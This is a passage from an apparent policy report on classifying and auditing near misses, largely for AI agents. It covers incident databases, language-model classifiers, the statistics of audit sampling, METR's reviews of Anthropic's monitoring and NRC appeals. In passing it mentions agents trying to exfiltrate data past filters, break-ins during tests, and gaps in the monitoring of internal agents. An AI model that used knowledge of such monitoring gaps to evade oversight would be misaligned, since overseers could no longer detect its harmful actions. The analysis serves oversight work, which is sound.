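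His main objection is that it doesn't matter whether the patient would have died anyway. People analyse accidents to protect the next patient, and a tenfold overdose is just as dangerous a mistake if this patient had only days to live. That is a good argument for asking what would happen if the mistake recurred, as the American device rule does. It is less helpful to an agency deciding which of 500 reports to read first, because it can sort them by few things other than how close each event came to harm.

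Manaseki-Holland and colleagues object on different grounds. They think a reviewer's rating of "60% preventable" probably indicates a more preventable death than "20%" does, but they see no evidence that it corresponds to a real probability of 60%. They also think it makes no sense to draw a line at 50% and treat the deaths on either side as different in kind. They call the attempt "hubristic" and would have reviewers rate the quality of care instead.

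This is a serious problem for any rule that has a panel apply a probability threshold by intuition. But a developer can restart an agent from the same point 40 times, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The panel could then judge whether the simulated storage service behaves like the real one and whether the restart point is fair, and use the count of harmful runs to estimate the probability. Members should find those questions easier to agree on because they are about things that exist. For events that nobody can rerun, a ranking like the Airprox Board's is easier to defend than a probability threshold because it implies less precision.

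### Knowing how it ended

Reviewers nearly always know the outcome, and this affects their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured the second effect. They took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had injured a patient, some temporarily and some permanently. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury. They randomly divided the cases into two sets and gave them to 112 anesthesiologists who didn't know the purpose of the study. The anesthesiologists rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

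For identical care, changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Nobody is hurt in a near miss, so outcome bias probably makes reviewers more lenient. Caplan and colleagues didn't test this directly, since even their mildest cases involved an injury, but the effect probably extends to cases without one. An engineer who knows that the agent's target lost no data may find it hard to take the attempt seriously.

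The remedy is to end the file just before the intervention. In the plastic bag case, panel members would see the speeds, the gap and the start of the braking, but not the test driver pressing the accelerator or the two cars driving on. This also fits the formula, which uses only the evidence up to that moment.

Members will soon notice that every file stops early, and may conclude that every event ended safely. The organisers could prevent this by mixing in files from real accidents and uneventful journeys, cut off at a similar point. Since they know how these cases ended, they could also check how often the panel predicts correctly. They should exclude any member who predicts a collision in, for example, half of the uneventful journeys.

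### What an AI panel could hide

Hiding the developer's verdict from the panel is easy and probably matters most. The two SENATOR reviewers assigned a doubtful case did not know what the local doctor had decided. A panel judging an AI near miss should likewise vote before it sees the developer's classification or the simulation behind it. Members could then read the simulation and vote again. If many switched to "harmless", the organisers would know that the verdict depended on the developer's model and could have someone else test it.

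The staff can also leave out the company's name, the names of its engineers, any press coverage, and whether the classification would lead to a report or a fine. Otherwise, a member who thinks the fine is too high may call the event harmless to prevent it.

The developer's identity will often be obvious anyway. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would recognise a file about hundreds of agents with a shared message board. Files on less famous events may still contain the names of internal tools or a model's characteristic style of writing. In a drug trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, and two patients' files can look alike once staff have removed any mention of it. But AI developers build different systems and log different things, so even what is missing from a file could identify the developer.

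Medical reviewers have the same difficulty. Hogan and colleagues sent doctors only to hospitals they had no connection with, but the doctors worked on site, might have known the hospital's reputation and could have looked up its death rate. Klein and colleagues used records several years old so that committee members would be less likely to remember them. An AI panel can't wait several years, because the model will be gone by then.

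Hiding more of the file can also remove relevant evidence. A member judging whether a second filter would have stopped an agent needs to know how that filter works, and the description may identify the company. In that case, the panel should keep the description. Excluding people who have recently worked for the developer or a close competitor, and assigning the remaining members to cases at random, would reduce bias more than heavy redaction would.

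The organisers can check whether blacking out the developer's name works by asking each member to guess the developer after the vote. If members who guess correctly consistently judge the company more leniently than those who don't, blacking out the name isn't preventing bias.

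## Classification by incident databases and language models

An expert panel needs a case file, and for most AI near misses only the developer can supply one. Public databases classify AI failures without one, because their editors work mainly from news stories, court filings and company announcements. The editors have had to write rules for deciding from the outside whether something nearly went wrong.

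### Near harm in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue that opened in November 2020, covers any "alleged harm or near harm" in which an AI system played an important part. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the decision to include an event usually depends on whether someone alleges that it meets this definition. Editors check that a source supports the allegation, but they don't investigate it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

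Reports that describe a danger but no event go into a separate category called "issues". McGregor and colleagues proposed this category after such reports had accumulated in the editors' queue. At least nine of the reports concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and the editors were holding these back until someone documented the system misidentifying a Palestinian.

Under the current guide, dated 1 October 2026, a near miss counts as an incident rather than an issue if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something external prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard working as designed doesn't count as external. An event is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. It is also a near harm if a bank employee stops a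 customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, provided a source documents what happened.

This keeps the database from filling up with requests that chatbot filters block. But it can exclude serious near misses. For example, the agent that tries to send customer records to an outside server might get past both the filter and the network block before a human reviewer stops it. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and company procedures, so an editor could treat the reviewer as a built-in safeguard and leave the event out. An editor could treat Waymo's operator in Arizona the same way, because the operator's job was to take over. The nuclear regulator's method handles these cases better, because it estimates how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, whoever built them.

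Editors also have to judge whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. For a near miss, they therefore have to consider two hypotheticals. In the robot case, they would judge that somebody would have been hurt if the worker had not cut the power, and that nobody would have been in danger without the robot.

### Incident or hazard

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor follows the OECD's own definitions, so a near miss counts as a hazard. Applying those definitions to some of the AIID guide's examples gives different labels for the same events:

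| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Worker cuts power to a dangerous robot | Incident | Hazard |
| Robot detects the fault and shuts itself down | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Researchers describe a theoretical attack | Issue | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Self-driving car hits someone | Incident | Incident |

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) plan to align the AIID's "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category. That would help, but the two databases' counts still wouldn't match unless one of them also reclassified its near misses.

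The OECD uses language models to classify AI events reported in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Since November 2024, a small OpenAI model has discarded events that look irrelevant, and a larger one has sorted the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if the models first classify an event as an incident but then label two of its three articles "hazard", the event becomes a hazard.

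Counting articles is a poor way to classify a near miss, because the articles are rarely independent. If three newspapers rewrite one company's press release, their articles count as three votes. The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles may be recorded as separate events. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's admission and the outside investigators' report both came too late to be included in the original entry.

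### When people apply the rules

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents, along with two sets of questions that researchers had answered about some of them, and found recurring difficulties. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, but nobody can say exactly when the scandal began or whether it was one incident or thousands. Some harms affect society without a clear individual victim, and often the facts are missing. Paeth and colleagues describe the link between a system and a harm as "inherently counterfactual" and accept that it may be impossible to establish. They don't expect compulsory reporting to fully solve this, since even a developer's logs can be incomplete, corrupted or destroyed.

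The two sets of questions deal with uncertainty differently. CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, designed its set partly to separate harm, near misses and issues, and partly to make annotators more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. The other set, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the technical causes of 188 incidents. Annotators mark each answer as "known" or "potential", copy the passage that supports it and give their reasons. This would suit near misses well, because an editor could record as known that a worker cut the power, and as potential that the robot's arm would have hit her. A later editor with better evidence could change the second entry to known.

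*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and measured agreement between two annotators on 150 of them, before the two had discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had failed. When a report couldn't confirm that the harm had fully materialised, the annotators could flag a plausible worst case, and kappa for these flags was only 0.58.

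The worst-case flag is the closest the study comes to a near-miss judgment, and it was the least reliable, although kappa and alpha aren't strictly comparable. Agreement on it was still higher than the 0.45 between pairs of English doctors judging whether deaths were avoidable. But the doctors read whole medical records, while these annotators read short public accounts that gave them less to disagree about. Jiao and colleagues treat the flags as indicative only.

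Another way to handle missing facts is to agree in advance what to assume. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) assumed the "worst-case scenario" whenever a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong. Coders who follow such a convention will agree more often, but they will have no more evidence about what happened. The convention also counts every doubtful case as harmful, whereas a developer judging its own system has reason to count such cases as harmless.

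*The Agent Incident Registry* avoids some of this guessing by recording whether a real party suffered a consequence separately from how the event came to light. An attack by criminals can fail. A controlled test can hurt an outsider, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and a database that classified all tests as harmless would have misclassified that event.

### Escalation criteria on real incidents

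Gomez and colleagues found that their eight escalation criteria often needed facts that no single organisation had. They apply the criteria in order, starting with whether AI was a cause and ending with whether a closely averted incident revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved in the alleged ricin plot, which is probably why the case ended as "discard". Missing evidence had the same effect as evidence that AI played no part. A category for undecided events, like the UK Airprox Board's D rating, would have kept the case open.

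The evidence was also scattered. Developers often can't see the harm, and the police or a hospital may see an injury but not the conversation that led to it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the companies best placed to spot a hazard have the least incentive to report it. Pooling every developer's data would help with only some cases. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered one set of Russian influence campaigns, and the AI companies' records would not have revealed the pattern.

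Gomez and colleagues found that when harm builds up gradually, they could not answer whether it would have happened without the AI for a single interaction. At the peak, for example, users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues therefore grouped incidents with a shared cause and judged them together. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged their ten incidents differently.

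### Language models as classifiers

AI failures may soon generate more reports than people can read, so researchers increasingly use language models to classify them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to process the AIID's reports in two passes. The first pass summarises the incident and classifies the risk. The second rates the severity of the harm using only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The tool also rates its confidence and stores a short reason for each decision.

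In spot-checks, about 20% of severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points, and a few differed by much more. Mylius traced some of the larger differences to reports that lacked detail or were inconsistent. The stored reasons make such mistakes easier to find, but they can't replace facts missing from the journalist's report.

The most elaborate recent effort, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), examines whether companies warn investors about AI risks before something goes wrong. It assembled 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to company filings. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the incidents, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked a tenth of them. A label is void unless it includes a quotation that appears word for word in the source.

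Before labelling, a model screens events from the OECD monitor and drops any in which harm did not occur, including near misses. Incidents from the AIID don't pass through this screen, so the collection can include a near miss that an AIID editor recorded but leave out one that only the OECD recorded. This matters little for a study of disclosures about harm, but a count of near misses based on the collection would mostly reflect which database had recorded them.

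Allmendinger and colleagues use a majority of three runs for a narrower task, deciding whether two records describe the same incident. Two more runs check the pair, without access to the first answer, only if the first run finds a match. The researchers recheck only matches because a false match erases an incident, while a missed match just leaves a duplicate. A near-miss classifier could instead send every "harmless" verdict for more checks, because that verdict ends an inquiry.

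Claude Opus 5.5 agreed closely with a human who coded 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. The two Claude models also agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) and less well on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). These are good results for sorting what a report contains, but they don't test the screen, because the sample contained only incidents that passed it and none that it wrongly dropped.

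Other validation figures deserve more suspicion. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify the work tasks involved in AI incidents. Its agreement with humans on 100 incidents fell short of the target, so the researchers refined the prompt and ran it again on the same 100, and kappa rose to 0.97. Some of that gain may come from fitting the prompt to those incidents, so 100 new incidents would have been a fairer test.

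Agreement between runs of one model is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose a model always misclassifies 15% of reports because those reports omit a safeguard that would have prevented the harm, and has a 5% chance of a random error on each of the others in any run. With two possible labels, two runs will agree on about 92% of reports, but the majority label from three runs will be right on only 84%. Repetition reduces only the random mistakes. Those caused by the report or by the model's consistent biases remain, as they do when panel members share a blind spot.

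Using different models helps more, because their tendencies differ. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses votes from three models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, on 6,639 incidents, but all three models are given the same text. The counts are less reliable, according to the paper, for the 342 incidents written in the style of news stories. Most near misses would reach a public database in that form.

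A classifier may also be biased toward the company that built its model. The OECD's published method uses OpenAI's models, which would have to classify an OpenAI failure as an incident or a hazard. Mylius uses Anthropic's models, as do Allmendinger and colleagues. A database's operators could test for this bias fairly easily by swapping the company names in a sample of reports and checking whether the labels change.

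### What a press report can settle

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a self-driving car braked hard for a plastic bag and that the car behind nearly hit it. An AIID editor could record a near harm on that basis. But the classification depends on the gap between the cars and on how quickly the driver behind tended to react, and the story won't include either. If the company replies that its simulation showed no contact, the editor can add the reply to the record but can't tell who is right.

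When the press has only the company's version, a database entry repeats the company's original classification. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, greatly understated the number of agents until investigators saw the transcripts. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise a record when later reporting undermines it, which is an advantage over a system that stops collecting articles after four days. But editors can make such a revision only if someone with access to the evidence produces the later report.

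Most near misses never reach the press. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of even the publicly known incidents in their securities filings. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Counts drawn from these databases can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the entries were composite accounts covering many people, and three were safety tests.

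Databases are more useful for judging what would happen if a failure recurred. A developer that fully understands its own near miss may not know that a rival's similar system injured someone last year. An editor who presents the two records together gives a regulator reason to doubt a "harmless" classification. The regulator can then ask for the logs.

### Databases fed by near-miss reports

Better evidence would have to come from the companies. McGregor and colleagues suggested in 2022 that reporting systems include a tier that doesn't presume an event was an incident. A company could disclose an event before anyone classifies it, and a regulator could encourage this by waiving penalties. This suits near misses, because the company's first judgment would no longer determine whether outsiders hear of the event. Companies might file serious events in this lower tier and leave them there, so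 the database's staff would need the power to move them up.

Compulsory reports won't automatically fill this gap. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting, although there are precedents in aviation, industrial safety and finance. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require publication either. Compulsory reports could still contain much more detail than news stories. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's Code of Practice under which companies would report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis, but only after a serious incident.

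If governments run several reporting systems, as Wei and Heim suggest, one of them could be a confidential near-miss database. Its staff would receive the logs and the developer's classification, then publish a version without company names or details that could help an attacker. They should also be free to leave an event unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues similarly decline to give a figure for harm when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or experts can't agree, and they report that as a finding.

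Such a database would also need a rule for repeated events. The AIID calls a new event a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. The 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model filed with the State Department could be recorded as one incident with 19 variants. Staff would investigate the cause once and still have a record of how often the problem occurred.

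## Auditing the events a developer ruled harmless

A near-miss database that relies on company reports will contain only the events companies choose to send. Suppose a developer's agents trigger 50,200 safety interventions in a year, mostly filters blocking an action. The developer reports 200 as near misses and rules the other 50,000 harmless. A regulator could reinvestigate all 200 reports, agree with every one, and still not know how many of the other 50,000 events were near misses.

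To estimate how often a developer wrongly rules events harmless, an auditor needs the full event log. The auditor draws a sample of the events ruled harmless and has reviewers judge them without seeing the developer's verdicts. The rule should state in advance what happens if the estimated error rate is too high.

### A complete log

An event has to enter the log before anyone decides whether it mattered. Software can record an event whenever a filter blocks an action, a person stops an agent or a test driver takes over. If the software numbers the events in order, deleting one leaves a gap.

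Even a developer that is trying to find every event can start from an incomplete list. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first scan missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth break-in, so no random sample of the 141,000 transcripts in that scan could have included it.

The auditor can check the log against a list that the developer did not compile. Suppose customers' support tickets describe 40 occasions when somebody stopped an agent, and 36 of them appear in the log. The log is then about 90% complete for events that customers notice, and may be less complete for the rest. Some events happen on other organisations' computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A developer's log may not include such an event unless the tester reports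 it to the developer.

### What 300 clean events can show

Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the 50,000 events at random and finds no missed near misses. If the developer's true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the rulings were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but 1% of 50,000 events is 500 missed near misses. For a sample of *n* events with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

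| Errors found in 300 | Best estimate of missed near misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 167 | 790 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,280 |

This developer reported only 200 near misses. If it missed another 500, it caught 200 out of 700, or 29%, even with an error rate of 1%. The auditor should publish the share it caught alongside the error rate.

Lowering the limit to 50 missed near misses would take a clean sample of about 3,000. Larger logs are much harder to audit this way. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, its first filter excluded about 472 million. A clean random sample of 300 excluded transcripts would still be consistent with as many as 4.7 million mistakes, and ruling out more than 100 would mean reading about 14 million transcripts. Random sampling can show that mistakes are uncommon, but finding very rare ones takes a targeted search.

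The auditor can test a targeted search by checking whether it finds known cases. Anthropic's wider search found all four known break-ins again. This is some evidence that the search works, but not much, because a search that catches only 47% of break-ins would still find all four about one time in twenty, and Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search. An auditor could plant 59 disguised cases in the log. If the search found them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like them.

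### Sampling severe events more heavily

Missing some near misses matters much more than missing others. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 events could have done severe damage, because the agent had reached an outside system or only one safeguard was left. A random sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. The auditor could instead take 200 from the severe group and 100 from the rest. If neither sample contains an error, the limits for each group are:

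| Sample | Severe near misses missed | Other near misses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random (about 12 severe) | Up to 440 | Up to 500 |
| 200 severe, 100 others | Up to 30 | Up to 1,420 |

The second sample takes the same amount of work but gives the auditor far more information about severe events and less about minor ones, which is usually preferable.

If the auditor finds errors, the estimate of missed near misses has to allow for the uneven sampling. Each severe event in the sample represents 10 events in the log, and each minor one represents 480. If the auditor finds four errors in the severe group and none in the minor group, the estimate is therefore about 40 missed near misses. Applying the raw rate of four errors in 300 to the whole log would give 667.

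The developer should not decide which events are severe, since it could put its most embarrassing ones in the group that auditors sample lightly. It is safer to sort events by facts in the log, such as whether the agent reached an outside computer or who built the test. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so an auditor who found one would have had good reason to read everything else from that partner. Some of the sample should still be random, because the auditor may also be wrong about what is risky.

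### When the auditor raises false alarms

If reviewers see only events the developer ruled harmless, they will soon work out that verdict even if nobody tells them, so the auditor should include some events that the developer reported.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when near misses are rare, their mistakes can outnumber the developer's. Suppose 100 of the 50,000 events, or 0.2%, are really near misses. Rates this low are realistic, since more than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements led to no contact. Suppose also that a reviewer recognises 90% of near misses and correctly clears 95% of harmless events (a specificity of 95%). If she read the whole log, she would flag 90 near misses and 2,495 harmless events, so only 3.5% of her flags would be right.

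In a sample of 300, she would flag about 15 harmless events and probably no more than one real near miss. An auditor who assumed all her flags were correct would estimate the developer's error rate at about 5% and accuse it of missing about 2,600 near misses, when it had missed 100.

Sending each flagged event to another reviewer helps a great deal, provided the reviewers make their mistakes independently:

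| Reviewers who must all agree | Real near misses flagged | Harmless events flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2,495 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 81 | 125 | 39% |
| 3 | 73 | 6 | 92% |

However, three reviewers miss 27 of the 100 real near misses, while one misses 10. If all three trust the same faulty simulation, they will also repeat each other's false alarms. For an AI agent, rerunning the flagged events from just before the intervention would be a better second check than another reviewer's opinion.

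The auditor can also correct the estimate arithmetically, if the reviewer's own error rates are known from test cases:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of near misses recognised − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (5.17% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or 0.2%, which matches the true rate. But in a sample of 300, the number of flags could easily range from 8 to 23 by chance alone. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from below zero to about 3%, or 1,500 missed near misses, so one reviewer and 300 files are not enough to tell a careful developer from a bad one.

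### What a missed near miss should cost

If a developer hides one near miss among 50,000 events, a random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including it. Even if discovery always led to New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first failure to report, the expected fine would be only $6,000. If the developer hides 500 near misses, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Random audits are therefore much better at deterring developers from routinely hiding near misses than from hiding a single one.

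When the auditor samples severe events more heavily, a smaller penalty can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the developer's own threshold for reporting was 50%, while society's was 10%. Adding an expected penalty of eight times the cost of a false alarm would close that gap. The actual penalty has to be over 1,300 times that cost if the auditor samples 0.6% of events, but only 80 times if the auditor samples 10%, as with the severe group above.

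Fining a company for every honest error would encourage it to report everything. A better first response to a high error rate is to make the developer pay for a fresh review of the whole group of events in which the errors were found. Large fines could be reserved for unlogged events and missing records, which an honest company can avoid.

### Inspecting complaint files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already audits decisions like these for medical devices. Its inspectors can read and copy the files that manufacturers must keep on these decisions. They can also search customers' complaints for events that the manufacturer should have considered. The inspection guide that the FDA introduced in 1999 included tables showing how many records to pull. For example, inspectors who found no defects in 72 records could conclude that fewer than 5% of all the records were defective.

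In June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam inside could break down and users could inhale it. The company had sent the FDA 30 reports about the problem over the previous ten years. When inspectors visited later that year, a search of its complaints since 2008 for words such as "foam", "particles" and "black" returned more than 222,000 results. Most were probably not missed reports, since a word like "black" matches many irrelevant complaints, but the gap between 222,000 results and 30 reports is a good reason to review them. By late 2024 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports about the foam, although publicity about the recall must have prompted many of them.

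The search worked because the complaints still existed and the inspectors had a legal right to see them. It also came after the recall, when the inspectors knew which words to look for. Reviewing a random sample of complaints in 2015 might have revealed the problem six years earlier.

### What Cruise left out

An audit can also fail because the developer's account of an event is incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

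Cruise met regulators the next day. The California DMV said that the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

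The woman was badly injured, so this was not a near miss. Regulators knew about the collision almost immediately but still could not rely on the company's description of it. A near miss has no victim who can correct the company's account, so the auditor's sample has to include the original video or logs.

New regulations have since given the California DMV more ways to get information from companies. The DMV says they let it request "specific information on incidents" involving self-driving cars on public roads. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes notices that require a company to provide information about traffic violations, unpermitted driving, risky behaviour by a vehicle or other issues. Risky behaviour could include a near miss. But the DMV would probably never hear of an encounter like the one in Arizona, so it would not know to ask about it.

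Since 1 July 2026, the regulations have also allowed police officers to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Companies must also report traffic violations themselves. The DMV could compare the notices with these reports to estimate how many violations each company fails to report, and use the estimates to decide which company's logs to examine first.

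Each company must now submit a safety case, a document arguing that its cars are safe enough for a permit, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to evaluate it. The company must describe how its evidence supports the argument but need not submit all the evidence, which the DMV says could be "highly technical and voluminous". If the DMV asked them to, the experts could draw a sample of takeovers and check it against the argument.

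### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit of an AI developer's reassuring conclusions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

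Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, which includes examples Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic had an understandable reason to withhold some of the details, because attackers, or future models trained on the text, could learn from them how to get around the monitoring.

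Weak monitoring matters to an auditor because monitoring determines which events are on the list. One of Anthropic's monitors covers roughly half of what the company's internal agents read and write. A second stage removes false positives, and researchers then read about 50 records a week. If they read only flagged records, they can't tell how many serious ones the filters discard. If they also read ten discarded records a week, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong in a year, they could put the share of discarded records that are serious below about 0.6%.

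Jurkovic and colleagues did not draw a sample of events themselves. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could not settle this disagreement about a first classification, even after seeing extensive private data. In its related assessment, it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

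### The auditors promised under the White House accord

More outside auditors are coming under a voluntary accord that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives reports from all of these people. The controls should include measures to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

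That last control could let an auditor examine near misses. To judge whether it works, an auditor could reasonably ask for a list of every time it stopped a model, with the company's verdict on each. The internal team is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems it identifies, so the team's records should show which events the company considered problems.

It is not known whether any auditor will be allowed to see the events a developer ruled harmless. The published commitments do not mention near misses, event logs or samples. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will each hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. That could mean continuous access to incident records or one visit a year. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal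 controls, so an auditor who starts on 1 January may have no agreed standards to test those controls against for a month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from rules requiring accredited assessors. But she rightly warns that an evaluator can agree to examine very little, issue a favourable report and leave customers thinking it covers the whole system. An auditor hired to check only the incidents a company reported could truthfully certify every one and miss all 500 near misses in the example above.

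Anthropic has been more specific than the accord. In October, it announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. It also required that evaluators not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds 30 near misses that the company overlooked, the accord does not require the company to tell a regulator about any of them.

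## Contesting a classification

An auditor who finds 30 near misses among the events a company ruled harmless may be wrong about some of them, and the company will want to say so. Other people may object that the company was wrong to rule an event harmless, such as a customer whose backups an agent nearly deleted or one of the company's own engineers. American nuclear regulation has a detailed procedure for objections from companies. In AI, usually only the company classifies an event, so most challenges have to come from people with much less evidence than the company has.

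### How a nuclear operator disputes a finding

Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), an inspector first assesses how serious an operator's failing is. If the finding looks worse than green, a panel of NRC managers reviews it and sets a preliminary colour. The operator can accept that colour, reply in writing, or present its own analysis at a public meeting called a Regulatory Conference. The panel considers the reply and the NRC issues a final colour. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

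A small fact presented at the conference can change a finding's color. In the earlier pump example, 30 days without the pump made the finding white and 31 days made it yellow. The NRC counts repair time, so 29 days of failure and two days of repairs make the finding yellow. If the operator has a log showing that the pump ran normally on the second of those 31 days, the first two days no longer count, the total falls to 29, and the finding returns to white.

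An operator that still disagrees has 30 days to appeal, under rules that the NRC (2024) last revised in November 2024. It can appeal on three grounds:

- The staff departed from their own guidance or didn't justify the result.
- They ignored verifiable facts about the plant that the operator had already given them.
- The operator has new information, and had told the NRC beforehand that it was coming.

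An operator that neither attended a conference nor replied in writing can't appeal at all.

The NRC takes up to 30 days to decide whether to hear the appeal and another 45 to rule on it. The official in charge picks a panel of at least two technical experts and an enforcement specialist. Only one member has to be new to the case, so the others may be reviewing work they took part in. The panel can recommend a higher colour as well as a lower one, which should discourage speculative appeals. Senior NRC officials make the final decision, and there is no further appeal within the process.

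Entergy, which operates the two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One, got one of two proposed NRC findings lowered after an accident at the plant. In March 2013 a temporary crane collapsed there and dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons. The accident killed a worker, cut off outside power to one reactor and caused the other to shut down, but neither core was damaged. A year later the NRC proposed a red finding for the first reactor and a yellow one for the second. Entergy argued its case at a conference in May 2014, and in June the NRC lowered the red finding to yellow and left the yellow one unchanged. Entergy got the change without an appeal, but the final findings came almost 15 months after the accident.

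Under the NRC's current timetable, a finding that goes through a full appeal can take 360 days. The agency warns its staff not to let appeals become "a protracted review requiring extensive staff resources".

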